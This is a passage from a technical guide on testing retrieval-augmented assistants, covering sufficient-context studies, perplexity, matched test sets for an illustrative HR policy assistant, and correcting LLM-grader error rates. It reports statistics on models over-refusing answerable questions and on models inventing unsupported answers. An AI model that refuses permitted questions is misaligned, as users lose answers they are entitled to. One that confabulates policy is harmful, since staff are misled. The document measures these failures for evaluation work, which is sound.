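Joren and colleagues split the results of several models by whether the text supplied with each question was sufficient to answer it. They used 452 FreshQA questions about facts that change over time, with web pages that people had chosen to support the answers. They also sampled 500 questions from MuSiQue, whose questions each need two to four facts, and 500 from HotpotQA, which draws on Wikipedia. The rater found the text sufficient for 77% of the FreshQA questions but only about 45% of those from each of the other two benchmarks. A language model then graded each reply as correct, wrong or an abstention. The table gives the share of replies that were correct with sufficient text, followed by the share that were correct with insufficient text.

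| Model | FreshQA | MuSiQue | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 89.1% / 41.2% | 83.4% / 49.5% | 67.5% / 49.4% |
| GPT-4o | 89.1% / 44.1% | 83.4% / 61.4% | 71.9% / 59.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 73.1% / 33.3% | 74.0% / 40.4% | 66.7% / 38.3% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 27.5% / 6.9% | 23.3% / 10.1% | 64.1% / 37.9% |

Joren and colleagues found that every model did better with sufficient text, but the three larger ones were still right 35% to 62% of the time without it. They think knowledge from training explains most of these correct answers. They also found yes-or-no questions that a model could guess, questions where the text supplied one fact and the model remembered the other, ambiguous questions where the model guessed the intended meaning, and mistakes by the rater. The policy probe would count most of these correct replies as unsupported answers.

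The results on the 115 hand-labelled cases were quite different. When the text was insufficient, the five models tested answered correctly in only 8% to 23% of cases, abstained in 50% to 73% and answered wrongly in 15% to 40%. Abstention was the most common response for every model, although the study's general conclusion is that models often answer wrongly when they should abstain. Joren and colleagues had picked these questions to depend on the text, which left less room for guessing. A failure rate for "insufficient text" therefore means little without a description of the questions.

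Joren and colleagues also found that models abstain less when given retrieved text. Gemini 1.5 Pro's abstention rate fell from 100% to 18.6%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 84.1% to 52%, and GPT-4o's from 34.4% to 31.2%. They suggest that having any text may make a model more confident. However, some of the drop is the intended effect of retrieval. Gemini's 100% rate was on FreshQA, where a model without current information has good reason to abstain and where most of the retrieved text was sufficient.

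These models date from 2024, but tests published in 2026 still find both kinds of error. Chen and colleagues told 12 open models to reply "unanswerable" if the documents lacked the answer, then gave each model 300 questions with sufficient text and 300 with insufficient text. The models answered between 40.0% and 99.3% of the questions with insufficient text and refused up to 29.7% of those with sufficient text. Models that answered fewer questions with insufficient text often refused more questions with sufficient text. For example, Qwen3-14B answered 40.7% of the questions with insufficient text and refused 27.0% of those with sufficient text, while Zephyr-7B answered 82.7% and refused 3.0%.

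*Rethinking Agentic RAG* (2026) tested two systems that can search repeatedly, after removing the supporting passages from their collections. The systems refused to answer 77% and 83% of the questions on average, and gave wrong answers to 13% and 8%. They still answered the rest correctly.

Larger models over-refuse too. *LIT-RAGBench* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4 abstained on 14.8% of Japanese questions and 37.0% of English questions that it had enough information to answer. In *Less but Sufficient* (2026), GPT-5 abstained on 17.3% of family-relationship questions that the text clearly answered, and on 32.3% with reasoning mode on. Both models date from 2025, and Chen and colleagues' open models are fairly small, so these figures don't measure how often the leading models of late 2026 fail.

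Elchafei and colleagues attribute errors mainly to the model rather than the search. They broke questions into smaller ones and asked each in three ways: with only the passages allowed as evidence, with the model's own knowledge allowed too, and with no passages. On medical questions, they concluded that models had overridden relevant evidence in 28.4% of cases and that the search had found nothing relevant in 7.0%. But they inferred an override when the model failed using only the passages and succeeded in one of the other two ways. The same pattern would appear if the passages were relevant but insufficient, so some of the 28.4% may be search failures. Independent labels for whether the passages contain enough information to answer the question could separate the two.

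### The model's own confidence

Retrieval confidence, which describes the passages a model receives, can differ from the model's confidence in the words it writes. *Towards Dependable Retrieval-Augmented Generation Using Factual Confidence Prediction* (2026) measures the two separately so that a builder can tell whether retrieval or generation is weak.

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives each one a probability. Perplexity summarises those probabilities over an answer of n tokens:

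perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ log p)

Here p is the probability of each token given everything before it, including the retrieved text. If every token had a probability of 0.5, the perplexity would be 2. A lower perplexity means the answer was more predictable to the model. *Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues, 2026) lists several alternatives, such as asking the model whether its answer is true or sampling several answers and comparing them.

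In *When Does Uncertainty Measure RAG Hallucination Risk?*, Ansari and Agrahari (2026) tested whether models are less sure of claims that their passages don't support, using four open models and two question sets. They first had models plant errors, for example by changing a name, date or number to one that the passages didn't support. They matched supported and unsupported answers by length, since length alone might have distinguished them. Perplexity separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.91, where 1 would mean that every unsupported answer had a higher perplexity than every supported one.

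They then gave the models only the top passage and looked at unsupported answers that arose naturally. For two combinations of model and question set, the AUROC fell to 0.285 and 0.200, so the models were usually more confident in their unsupported answers than in their supported ones. Ansari and Agrahari explain that a model can fill in a missing fact from memory, and the result can be entirely predictable to it. With two passages, the AUROC for the same combinations recovered to about 0.75.

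The reversal is based on small samples. Each combination had 100 answers, and one had only 7 supported answers, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.069 to 0.398. Some answers labelled unsupported were abstentions that repeated an unsupported name from the question. Those wouldn't count as failures under the policy probe, and they may account for part of the effect.

Ansari and Agrahari also tried perplexity on 875 answers from RAGTruth, in which people had marked the errors. The average AUROC was 0.584, not far above chance. Planted errors are probably easier to detect because a model has to be told to make them, so they tend to be words it wouldn't have chosen. The RAGTruth result is a better guide to what perplexity would catch in the policy assistant.

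Fadeeva and colleagues deal with the problem by splitting the probability that a claim is true into two cases:

P(true) = P(supported) × P(true | supported) + P(unsupported) × P(true | unsupported)

They estimate each part differently. In long answers, they treat an unsupported claim as coming from the model's memory, so they remove the passages from the input and measure the probability the model assigns to the claim without them. They aim to catch false claims, while the policy probe is meant to catch unsupported ones, but in both cases the builder needs to know whether the text supports an answer before learning much from the model's confidence in it.

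The builder can record each reply's perplexity if the model's provider makes token probabilities available, but shouldn't use it to define the condition. The condition has to describe the assistant's situation before it replied, and perplexity depends on the reply. If perplexity defined the condition, testing a new model would change which questions counted as well as how often the model failed on them.

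### Hard questions and missing answers

The four-cell table describes questions as they arrived, so the questions in one cell may differ from those in another. Retrieval often works poorly on hard questions. If an employee asks how parental leave works during a secondment abroad, the assistant may retrieve poor passages because no single page covers the topic. It might also get the answer wrong even with the right pages. Some of the difference between the cells could therefore come from the questions rather than the missing text.

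The same problem affects a figure from the Sufficient Context study. Rashtchian and Juan report that Gemma gave wrong answers to 10.2% of questions with no retrieved text and 66.1% with insufficient text. The first rate covers all the questions in a benchmark, while the second covers only those whose retrieved text was insufficient. Those questions may well have been harder to begin with, so the two rates don't show that insufficient text caused the increase.

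High confidence can't itself make the model invent a policy, because the model never sees the similarity score. If 45 of the 70 questions in the worst cell were about travel expenses, the 50% rate might be due to travel pages containing many figures the model can borrow. The observed rate still measures how often staff get a false policy in that situation. To find out whether the missing text causes the failure, the builder has to change the text while keeping the question the same.

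The choice of denominator can also determine whether a new version looks better or worse. In the worst cell, the assistant abstained on 20 of the 70 questions and confabulated on 35 of the 50 it answered, or 70%. Suppose a new version abstains on 50 questions and confabulates on 16 of the 20 it answers. Its rate among answered questions rises to 80%, but its rate among all 70 falls from 50% to 23%, and far fewer employees would receive a false policy.

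The two versions answered different sets of questions, and the new one probably abstained on those that were easiest for it to recognise as unanswerable. If only answered questions are counted, each version's abstentions determine which questions it is scored on. Quite different products can also look alike. In *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), three commercial RAG products were 97% to 98% accurate on the questions they answered, but their abstention rates ranged from 0.2% to 11.1%. The policy assistant's conditional failure rate is therefore the number of failures in a cell divided by the number of questions in that cell, including those the assistant abstained on.

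## Building test questions and matched controls

Test questions can come from logged failures, a random sample of traffic, edited real questions, or a program that writes them from scratch. The choice of source affects what the failure rate measures.

### Where the questions come from

Logged failures are quick to collect, record mistakes that real employees encountered, and are good for checking whether a fix worked. They can't show how common the failure is, because the builder chose them for having failed. They also tend to make any new version look better than the old one. Models usually pick their words partly at random, so the assistant may fail a question once and pass it on the next run. Suppose it fails each of 100 questions half the time. About 50 will fail on the first run, and if the builder reruns only those, about 25 will pass even though nothing has changed. This effect could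 account for some of the drop from 14 failures to 10 after the builder changed the policy assistant's instructions.

A random sample of traffic shows how common the failure is. In the four-cell table, it occurred in 5% of the 1,000 questions. But random sampling is a slow way to collect cases. Only 70 of those questions met the probe's condition, so the builder would have to label the text for about 4,300 questions to get 300 that meet it.

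Editing real questions is faster. The builder takes a logged question that the documents answer, then changes the question or the text so that the documents no longer answer it. This keeps the employees' own wording, but some questions are easier to edit than others. In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, Setiawan (2026) replaced the answers in passages from two standard question sets, but could make a clean replacement for only 40% of the questions in one set and 66% in the other. With the original passages, models scored higher on those questions than on the rest, by 23 and 11 percentage points respectively.

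For one of the two tests in *RefusalBench*, Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) deliberately started with 100 easy questions, which all the leading models in the study had answered correctly. Language models then edited each question or its accompanying text to introduce a flaw, such as missing information or a false premise. If a model fails on the edited version, the difficulty of the original question probably isn't the reason. However, the results don't show what happens on hard questions, where a real assistant may fail more often.

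Fully synthetic questions are cheap to produce in large numbers, and the builder knows the right answers. But they may not resemble what staff ask, and the way a program writes them can favour some systems. *Automating Multi-Hop RAG Evaluation via TRIAD* (2026), which describes a method for generating questions from retrieved documents, notes that systems with a search method similar to the one used to retrieve those documents could gain an advantage.

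For the policy assistant, the builder edits real cases, starting with 240 randomly chosen questions from the logs that the documents answer. (All figures for the assistant remain illustrative.)

### Making the text insufficient

| Method | Example | What the model may know from training | Likely retrieval confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the passage that holds the answer | Remove the page on hotels abroad | Typical hotel limits, or the company's own limit if it is public | Depends on the next-best page |
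| Substitute a near miss | Leave the page on domestic hotels, or the 2024 page for a question about 2026 | The same | High |
| Ask about something the collection lacks | Ask about pet insurance, which no page covers | What other employers offer | Usually low |
| Ask about an invented entity | Ask for the spending limit on the "Halden card", which doesn't exist | Nothing about the card, but plenty about company cards | High if the rest of the question matches a page |

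A builder who removes a passage should replace it with another. *RaguTeam at SemEval-2026 Task 8* (2026), a competition entry, reports that all 97 unanswerable questions in one of the competition's tests came with no passages. A program that replied "I don't know" whenever it received no passages would have got a perfect score on them. The TRIAD test supplies five irrelevant documents. Like the policy probe, it counts an answer from memory as a failure even if the answer is true. But irrelevant documents are easier to dismiss than what a real search returns. Setiawan replaced the removed passages with the highest-ranked ones that didn't contain the answer. Three small models, told to abstain if the text was insufficient, still answered no more than 1% of these questions.

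A near miss must be close to the question without answering it. A page for the wrong year counts as a near miss only if both the question and the page specify a year. For example, a page headed "2024 rates" is insufficient when an employee asks for the 2026 limit. If neither mentions a year, the text is sufficient, as with the outdated page that gives the £150 limit.

Setiawan also tested passages in which a wrong name, date or number replaced the right one, and counted any answer as a failure. With the same instruction to abstain, the three models answered 41.6% of these questions on average, and 63% of their answers repeated the planted error. This is a serious weakness if a document collection contains errors. But the altered passage still counts as sufficient to answer the question, so if the builder mixed such cases into the policy probe, the assistant would appear to invent policies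 when it had kept to its documents.

A model may be able to answer a question from its training data even when the collection lacks the answer. In *Evaluating Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems on Unanswerable, Uncheatable, Realistic, Multi-hop Queries*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) wrote questions from recent outside articles, hoping that these weren't in the models' training data. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o still gave the expected answer to 12% to 19% of the questions, compared with 26% to 39% for questions from an earlier method. Such questions are also a problem for testing the policy assistant, because the search will usually return a weak match when no page covers the topic, and the question then won't meet the probe's condition.

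A model can't know anything about an invented entity, so any specific claim it makes about one is made up. The disadvantage of asking about one is that staff rarely ask about things that don't exist. Models can also abstain and still make things up. *PhantomBench* (2026), a test built on invented concepts, found that 17.2% of 64 inspected abstentions contained false or invented information about related concepts.

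### A run with no documents

To find out what the model already knows, the builder asks it each question without any passages. The instructions for this run should ask for a best guess, because keeping the policy assistant's usual instruction to answer only from the passages would mostly test whether the model follows that instruction. Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, gave GPT-4o 100 questions about common misconceptions without any supporting text. It answered all 100 under ordinary instructions and none when told to abstain without sufficient evidence. In Setiawan's tests, one of the three models abstained on 95% of the questions from one set when it had no documents, which gives little idea of what it knew.

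The results help explain where an unsupported answer came from. If the model answers £150 for hotels abroad when it has no documents, but £120 when it has the page on domestic hotels, it probably took the second figure from the page. If it gives the correct limit, £180, both times, it probably learned the limit in training or made the same good guess twice. A builder counting confabulations needs to separate questions the model can already answer, because a model that has learned the answer is less likely to give a false one.

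One run covers both the removed passage and the near miss because they use the same question. If the collection lacks the topic, the builder needs an outside source to check the model's guess. No guess about an invented entity can be right, so the run shows only how readily the model makes up an answer.

### A matched set for the policy assistant

A matched control is a test question identical to another except for the one feature under test. Each of the policy assistant's matched sets contains one question and three versions of the retrieved text. Here is the set for "What's the nightly hotel limit for trips abroad?"

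| Version | Retrieved text | Top similarity score | Right reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer present | Hotels abroad (£180), domestic hotels (£120), flights, meals, rail | 0.88 | £180 |
| Near miss only | Domestic hotels (£120), flights, meals, rail, car hire | 0.82 | Abstain |
| Neither | Flights, meals, rail, car hire, expense forms | 0.71 | Abstain |

The builder makes each version by removing pages from a test copy of the collection and running the search again, so the scores and replacement passages are those the real search step would produce. The page on domestic hotels stays in the answer-present version so that each version differs from the next by only one page. The near-miss version scores above the 0.75 threshold and meets the probe's condition. The version with neither page scores below the threshold and serves only as a comparison.

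For 90 of the 240 questions, nothing scored 0.75 or above once the answer was removed. The remaining 150 over-represent subjects with many similar pages, such as travel, so the builder records which questions were dropped. The builder sets aside 50 of the matched sets and runs the assistant on the other 100.

| Version | Supported answers | Unsupported answers | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer present | 88 | 3 | 9 |
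| Near miss only | 0 | 68 | 32 |
| Neither | 0 | 30 | 70 |

The assistant gives a supported answer to 88 of these questions when the right page is present, so they aren't simply too hard for it. For 65 of those 88, it gives an unsupported answer when only the near miss remains. The question is the same each time, so its difficulty can't explain the change. Unsupported answers drop from 68 to 30 when the near miss is also removed, which suggests that the assistant fails more often when it has a similar policy to borrow from.

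The 68% rate is close to the 71% (50 of 70) in the random sample, but it doesn't measure how often staff receive an invented policy, because the builder put every question in the worst cell. Only 7% of the randomly sampled questions fell there.

The answer-present version also exposes over-refusal, since the assistant abstains on 9 of the 100 questions. It abstains on 8 of those 9 with the near miss too. Those 8 abstentions look correct, but they don't show that the assistant noticed the missing limit, because it abstains even when the limit is there.

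Without answerable versions of the questions, a system that refused everything would get a perfect score. In one of Muhamed and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o missed only 4.3% of the cases that called for a refusal, but it also refused more than 60% of the questions whose flaws were slight enough that a competent model should have answered them. Setiawan had models answer each question a second time without documents and abstain if the two answers disagreed. The models then gave answers for 13.3% of altered passages, down from 41.6%, but they also abstained on half of the questions they had previously answered correctly from good passages.

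A looser design uses different questions for each situation. Hintsanen used ten questions for each of five situations, including answerable questions and questions paired with related text that lacked the answer. GPT-4o's 10% over-refusal rate on the answerable questions therefore represents one refused question, and any difference between two situations could come from the questions rather than the situations.

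### RIKER, a simulated document collection

Roig (2025), in *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems*, created RIKER, a test of how well models answer questions from business documents. A program fills a database with invented people, companies and properties, and the relationships between them. It then uses templates to turn the database into leases, sales agents' field reports and staff evaluations. The documents share one pool of names, so the agent who closes a lease can also appear in the related field report and in a staff evaluation. Test builders usually start with documents and have to work out which facts they contain. In RIKER, the database already holds those facts, so a program can use it as the answer key to grade replies.

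About half of RIKER's questions ask for a fact from one document, and 40% require several documents. The remaining 10% or so have no answer. Some of these ask about an entity whose name the program never used in any document. Others ask for a detail that a document lacks, such as the pet deposit in a lease with no pet clause. The fabrication rate is the model's error rate on these unanswerable questions.

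Roig gave each model the whole collection in its input, with no search step. The first study ran 33 models at 32K (about 32,000) tokens, 24 at 128K and 11 at 200K, eight times each. A follow-up, *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026), ran 35 open-weight models with more questions at each length. The table gives fabrication rates at each length, with a dash where a study has no result. The follow-up figures are each model's lowest rate across four settings for how randomly it picks words and across the hardware it ran on.

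| Model | First study (%) | Follow-up (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.5 | 0.0 / 7.9 / – | 1.2 / 3.2 / – |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 40.9 / 9.6 / 15.2 | 7.0 / 8.0 / 10.3 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 6.8 / 15.8 / 24.1 | 12.2 / 16.9 / 27.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 34.1 / 20.0 / 24.5 | 19.8 / 22.1 / 33.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 35.2 / 32.5 / 33.0 | 25.3 / 29.8 / 26.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 28.4 / 47.1 / 48.9 | 28.1 / 38.8 / 43.3 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 28.4 / 40.0 / 36.4 | – |
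| GLM 4.6 | 10.2 / 22.9 / 78.6 | 7.0 / 13.8 / 69.5 |
| GLM 4.7 | – | 16.3 / 10.4 / 46.7 |

Roig concludes from the first study that most models fabricate more as the input gets longer, but the results for the 11 models tested at all three lengths are less clear. The fabrication rate rose at each step for only three of them, and for seven it was lower at 200K than at 32K. Qwen3-Next-80B's rate fell from 40.9% to 9.6%, then rose to 15.2%. Roig thinks the 40.9% is probably an artefact of too few questions. The 32K test had 110 questions, only about 11 of them unanswerable, and running them eight times doesn't add variety.

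The follow-up supports that explanation. Qwen3-Next-80B's rate at 32K was only 7.0%, and all 11 models tested at every length fabricated more at 200K than at 32K. But the rates of five of them didn't rise at every step. Qwen3-4B's rose and then fell almost to where it started, while GLM 4.7's fell from 16.3% to 10.4% before jumping to 46.7%. Some small dips may be due to choosing the best setting separately at each length, but GLM 4.7's jump is too large for that. A builder should therefore test at the length the system will use.

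How well a model found facts was a poor predictor of how often it fabricated them. At a context length of 32K, GLM 4.5 Air and Llama 3.1 70B both answered about nine in ten single-document questions correctly at their best settings, but their fabrication rates were 3.4% and 49.5%, respectively.

RIKER couldn't replace the policy probe because it has no search step, and so no retrieval confidence. Its documents are also tidier than a real company's, with no scanning errors or contradictions. The missing pet deposit is a fairly close match for the missing hotel limit, but the published fabrication rates combine questions like this with questions about invented entities.

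### Removing accidental clues

A model may react to something other than the missing evidence. If the builder removed the page on hotels abroad without replacing it, the near-miss version would be shorter, and the model might react to the length. If the page always came first, its position could matter as much as its content. Setiawan always used five passages and shuffled them. The policy assistant normally lists passages by score, so its builder keeps that order for the main run and reruns some sets in shuffled order to see whether the results change.

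Wording is less likely to reveal which questions are answerable in a matched set, since every version uses the same question. If a test takes its answerable questions from logs and a program writes the unanswerable ones, a model could learn to tell them apart by style. Edits to passages can also leave traces. For example, deleting only the sentence that gives the £180 limit might leave the heading "Limits for trips abroad" with nothing under it. Setiawan inspected 200 altered passages and found that 13% were broken, typically because the replacement was the wrong kind of thing. Planted errors are often easier to detect than natural ones, so the policy assistant's builder removes whole pages instead of rewriting them.

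A builder who has a language model edit the text should get someone else to check the result. Muhamed and colleagues had several models write edits and judge one another's. On one test, the models approved an average of 91.0% of their own edits and 82.1% of other models' edits. Removing information was among the hardest edits to do well. The two final tests kept only edits that every model had approved, but an expert who checked 180 edits from each rejected 6.9% in one and 11.7% in the other.

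### Phrasing and held-out questions

An assistant may invent a limit when an employee asks "hotel cap abroad??" but abstain when the same question is a full sentence. The builder therefore writes three phrasings of each question, modelled on the logs, and tests all three versions of the text with the same phrasing. The main run uses one phrasing per set and mixes styles across the 100 sets. A second run with the other phrasings shows whether the result depends on the wording.

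The builder keeps the 50 held-out sets away from anyone working on the assistant. If a developer adjusts the assistant's instructions until unsupported answers on the 100 near misses fall from 68% to 20%, but the rate on the held-out sets falls only to 45%, much of the improvement is specific to the questions the developer could see. All versions and phrasings of a question, and all questions that depend on the same page, have to stay on the same side of the split. Otherwise the developer will have seen part of the held-out test.

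Held-out questions lose their value once developers start making changes in response to the results. A synthetic test can supply replacements. Roig generated four RIKER collections with the same settings but different names, facts and questions. GLM-4.5's overall accuracy stayed between 83.0% and 84.4%, while the weakest of the four models tested scored between 33.8% and 39.9%.

### Checking that there is no answer

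If a supposedly unanswerable question has an answer in the text, the probe will count a good reply as a failure. Liu, Li and colleagues checked their questions by retrieving the ten best-matching passages for each and asking a language model whether they contained the answer. This is a reasonable first pass, but it can't catch an answer in a passage the search misses. The RaguTeam entry notes that even annotators who combine automatic and manual searches can miss relevant material, especially if it is scattered or paraphrased, and recommends using experts who know the whole collection.

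For each near-miss version, the builder first reads all five passages and confirms that they don't provide enough information to answer the question. The builder then searches the rest of the test copy, since another page with the answer could turn up if the company changed its search model. It helps to search for the answer in several forms, such as "£180", "180 GBP" and "one hundred and eighty pounds", and to ask the person in HR who maintains the policy where else the limit appears. If it is also in an old FAQ, the builder removes that page from the test copy and reruns the search. The builder repeats the check after each refresh of the test copy from the company's current documents, because a new page may contain the answer.

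## Grading the answers and computing the rate

The builder has to label the policy assistant's replies to the test questions. The four-cell table showed 35 confabulations among the 70 questions with high confidence and insufficient text, and 13 among the 630 with high confidence and sufficient text. (All figures for the assistant are illustrative.) Those counts are only as accurate as the labels. Even with perfect labels, the true rates would be somewhat uncertain, because 70 questions are a small sample of what staff might ask.

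### Labels and exact checks

The builder gives each reply one of four labels. The last column counts the 70 replies in the worst cell.

| Label | Meaning | Replies |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The reply answers the question and the retrieved text supports it | 0 |
| Abstention | The reply declines to answer or says the search found nothing relevant | 20 |
| Confabulation | The answer is unsupported, false and stated as fact | 35 |
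| Other | Anything else, such as an unsupported answer that is true or hedged | 15 |

The 15 "other" replies in this cell are all unsupported answers, so adding them to the 35 confabulations gives the probe's main count of 50. The calculations below use only the confabulations, but the same methods work for either count.

A short program can determine some labels exactly. It extracts every amount and date from a reply and searches for each one in the retrieved text. If the reply gives a limit of £150 and that number appears in neither the passages nor the employee's question, the answer is almost certainly unsupported. The exception is a figure the assistant calculated, such as £360 for three nights at £120. The program then compares the figure with HR's record of current policy to check whether it is true. These checks cost almost nothing and give the same result every time. They miss figures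 taken from the wrong policy, such as the £120 domestic limit, and claims that no limit exists.

Phrase lists can fail badly at finding abstentions. For *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) collected 2,500 replies from 25 models and had 151 people rate 300 of them for qualities such as guardedness, which covers caution and refusing ambiguous requests. Contreras also counted phrases that usually mark a refusal. Models that used more of these phrases got lower guardedness ratings, with a correlation of −0.42 on a scale from −1 to 1, so Contreras did not interpret the list's results. Word counts and a list of disclaimers passed the same check, with correlations of 0.44 and 0.41 with human ratings of wordiness. Guardedness is broader than refusal, so the refusal list may have counted refusals correctly and still measured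 caution poorly.

A phrase list would also mislabel some of the policy assistant's replies. "I couldn't find the limit for trips abroad, but it's normally £150" begins like an abstention, but it is a failure under the probe's definition.

### A language-model grader

The builder can use a language model to grade replies that a program can't. The grader gets the definition of the failure, the rulings on borderline replies, the employee's question, the retrieved text and the reply. It then gives a yes-or-no verdict on whether the reply gives an unsupported answer. If it decides that the retrieved text supports the answer, it has to quote the supporting sentence, and a program can check that the sentence is in the text.

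The builder withholds the similarity score, the sufficiency label and the name of the assistant's version from the grader, since any of these could influence the verdict. The grader answers separate yes-or-no questions about hedging and abstention. The builder checks details against HR's record, because a language model judging whether they are true might rely instead on what it learned in training about typical hotel limits.

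A broad request, such as a quality rating from 1 to 5, leaves the grader more room to respond to the wrong feature, such as length. Contreras had three leading models rate all 2,500 replies, and their wordiness ratings correlated with word count at 0.87, compared with 0.44 for the human ratings. The models seem to have relied much more on length than people did, though part of the difference may be noise because people rated far fewer replies.

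### Measuring the grader's errors

To find out how often the grader is wrong, a person labels a set of replies without seeing the grader's verdicts. Suppose the builder collects 200 replies from earlier runs, and the person labels 100 of them as confabulations.

| Human label | Grader flags a confabulation | Grader doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Confabulation | 90 | 10 |
| Not a confabulation | 3 | 97 |

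Sensitivity is the share of real failures that the grader flags, here 0.90. Specificity is the share of replies without the failure that it leaves unflagged, here 0.97.

Many studies report only Cohen's kappa, which measures how far two sets of labels agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The person and the grader agree on 187 of the 200 replies, or 93.5%. Given how often each reports a confabulation, they would agree on 50% by chance, so kappa is 0.87. But kappa depends on how common the failure is. If only 2% of the replies were confabulations, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a kappa of about 0.52, and only 38% of the grader's flags would be correct.

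*Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat, August 2026) shows how far graders can disagree. The researchers took 916 answers that a detection program had flagged in RAGTruth, the dataset in which people had marked unsupported passages. They tried three ways of repairing the unsupported claims, including having a model rewrite them. Three graders with identical instructions then checked every answer before and after repair. The second column below shows how many of the rewritten answers each grader labelled hallucinatory. The last two columns compare the graders' labels with the human labels on the original answers.

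| Grader | Rewritten answers flagged | Specificity | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 65.2% | 25.6% | 0.317 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70.5% | 21.6% | 0.203 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 97.7% | 2.3% | 0.029 |

The study has no human labels for the rewritten answers, so the true rate is unknown. The original answers explain some of the disagreement. People had found unsupported content in 740 of the 916 original answers, and the study's figures imply that Gemma agreed with the human label on 81% of them. A grader that flagged every answer would also have scored 81%, a problem that kappa and specificity make obvious.

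These graders may do better elsewhere. The detection program had wrongly flagged all 176 clean answers, so they were probably harder than usual. The graders also had to list every unsupported stretch of text, and a single one was enough to flag the whole answer, which makes false alarms more likely than a narrow yes-or-no question does. All three models date from 2024.

Some of the study's conclusions hold despite the graders' disagreement. Under all three graders, deleting unsupported claims left the fewest hallucinatory answers and rewriting them left the most. But rewriting reduced the rate by 28.4 percentage points with Qwen as the grader and only 1.5 with Gemma. A test builder with graders like these could perhaps say which repair removed the most unsupported content, but couldn't report a failure rate.

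For the policy assistant, the builder needs to check the grader in each cell. In the worst cell, many passages almost answer the question. A grader may accept the £120 domestic limit as support for a claim about trips abroad, which would lower its sensitivity there. In the cell with sufficient text, the grader is more likely to raise a false alarm, for instance by flagging a paraphrased rule as a confabulation. Sensitivity is hard to measure in that cell because 100 random replies would contain only about two confabulations.

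### Correcting the rate

If the builder knows the grader's error rates, the flags give an estimate of the true failure rate. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out the derivation. The flags consist of real failures that the grader catches plus false alarms on the other replies:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives:

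true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) applies the same formula to failure rates and requires the grader to do better than random guessing. A grader that guesses at random flags failures and other replies at the same rate, which makes the formula's denominator zero.

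If the counts in the four-cell table were this grader's flags, the worst cell's observed rate would be 50%, and its corrected rate would be (0.50 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.97 − 1), or 54%. There would probably be about 38 confabulations. The grader would have missed about four of them and raised one false alarm, leaving 35 flags.

The cell with high confidence and sufficient text has 13 flags in 630 replies, or 2.1%. The formula gives an impossible rate of −1.1% because a grader that wrongly flags 3% of clean replies would raise about 19 flags in this cell even if the assistant never confabulated. The builder can't distinguish this cell's rate from zero using the grader alone. A person should read the 13 flagged replies, which takes a few minutes, and a random 100 of the other 617. Each confabulation in that sample would represent about six among the 617.

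Lee, Zeng and colleagues (*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, 2025) tested the correction on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two models gave the better reply. They used GPT-4.1-mini as the grader to estimate how often each of six models won. The raw verdicts were biased for all six models, and the correction brought the average bias closer to zero for each.

They also show that the correction stays unbiased even if failures are more common in the human-labelled set than in the test, as long as the grader's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both. This is useful for the policy assistant, because half of its labelled set consists of confabulations. If near misses make the grader less sensitive, the builder has to measure sensitivity on near misses before correcting the rate in the worst cell.

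Prediction-powered inference offers another correction. A person labels a random sample of the replies from the test itself, and the builder adjusts the human rate by how far the grader's verdicts on that sample differ from its verdicts on the whole test:

corrected rate = human rate on sample + λ × (grader's rate on all replies − grader's rate on sample)

Suppose people find failures in 45% of the sample, while the grader flags 42% of the sample and 40% of all replies. With λ = 1, the corrected rate is 43%. The PPI++ method chooses λ from the data so that a poor grader has little influence on the result. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, presents software for this method and refuses to report any result with fewer than 15 human labels. The sample has to be random, so a set built to be half confabulations is unsuitable.

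### The interval around a rate

If the builder drew another 70 questions of the same kind, the assistant probably wouldn't confabulate on exactly 35 of them. A 95% confidence interval gives a range for the true rate, calculated by a method that would capture the true rate in 95% of repeated samples. For k failures in n questions, the Wilson interval is:

centre = (k + z²/2) / (n + z²)

half-width = z / (n + z²) × √(k(n − k)/n + z²/4)

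For a 95% interval, z is 1.96. With 35 failures in 70 questions, the centre is 50% and the half-width is 11.4 points, so the interval runs from about 39% to 61%. The denominator is all 70 questions in the cell, including the 20 on which the assistant abstained.

The more familiar textbook interval, p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n), gives nearly the same answer here, but it does badly with small samples and extreme rates. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated thousands of small tests with known true rates. With 100 questions, the textbook method's 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions they did worse. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one.

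The textbook interval is most clearly wrong when a test finds no failures, because its width is then zero, as if the true rate were known to be zero. An assistant that fails on 4.2% of questions still has a 5% chance of passing all 70 (0.958^70), so 0 failures in 70 is compatible with a true rate of about 4%. The two-sided Wilson interval has a slightly higher upper limit, 5.2%. To show that a rate is below 1%, the builder would need about 300 questions without a failure.

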